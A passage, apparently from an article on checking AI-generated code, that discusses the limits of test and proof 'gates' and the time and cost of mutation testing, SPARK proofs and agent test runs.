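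Even good gates cover only what someone thought to check. A function can satisfy both sorting rules and still be far too slow or scramble the caller's original list. Speed and side effects are easy to test once someone thinks of them. Regehr knows of no good oracle for whether a program has a sensible architecture, avoids needless complexity or has a polished interface, and he considers security only partly testable, so people still have to judge these.

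The time and money required vary widely. If a test suite takes 30 seconds, running it on 74 mutants, the average in TestSuiteBench, takes 37 minutes on one machine. A full run of Philipp's proofs takes hours. Three of the SPARK modules together needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp estimates that writing and proving the software by hand would take 20 to 40 times as many hours, but the estimate rests on a single comparison with a junior developer. Small gates can also take a lot of time. One participant in the Hacker News discussion had a model write a script to stop agents from running every test after a trivial change, then spent weeks refining its rules for exceptions.
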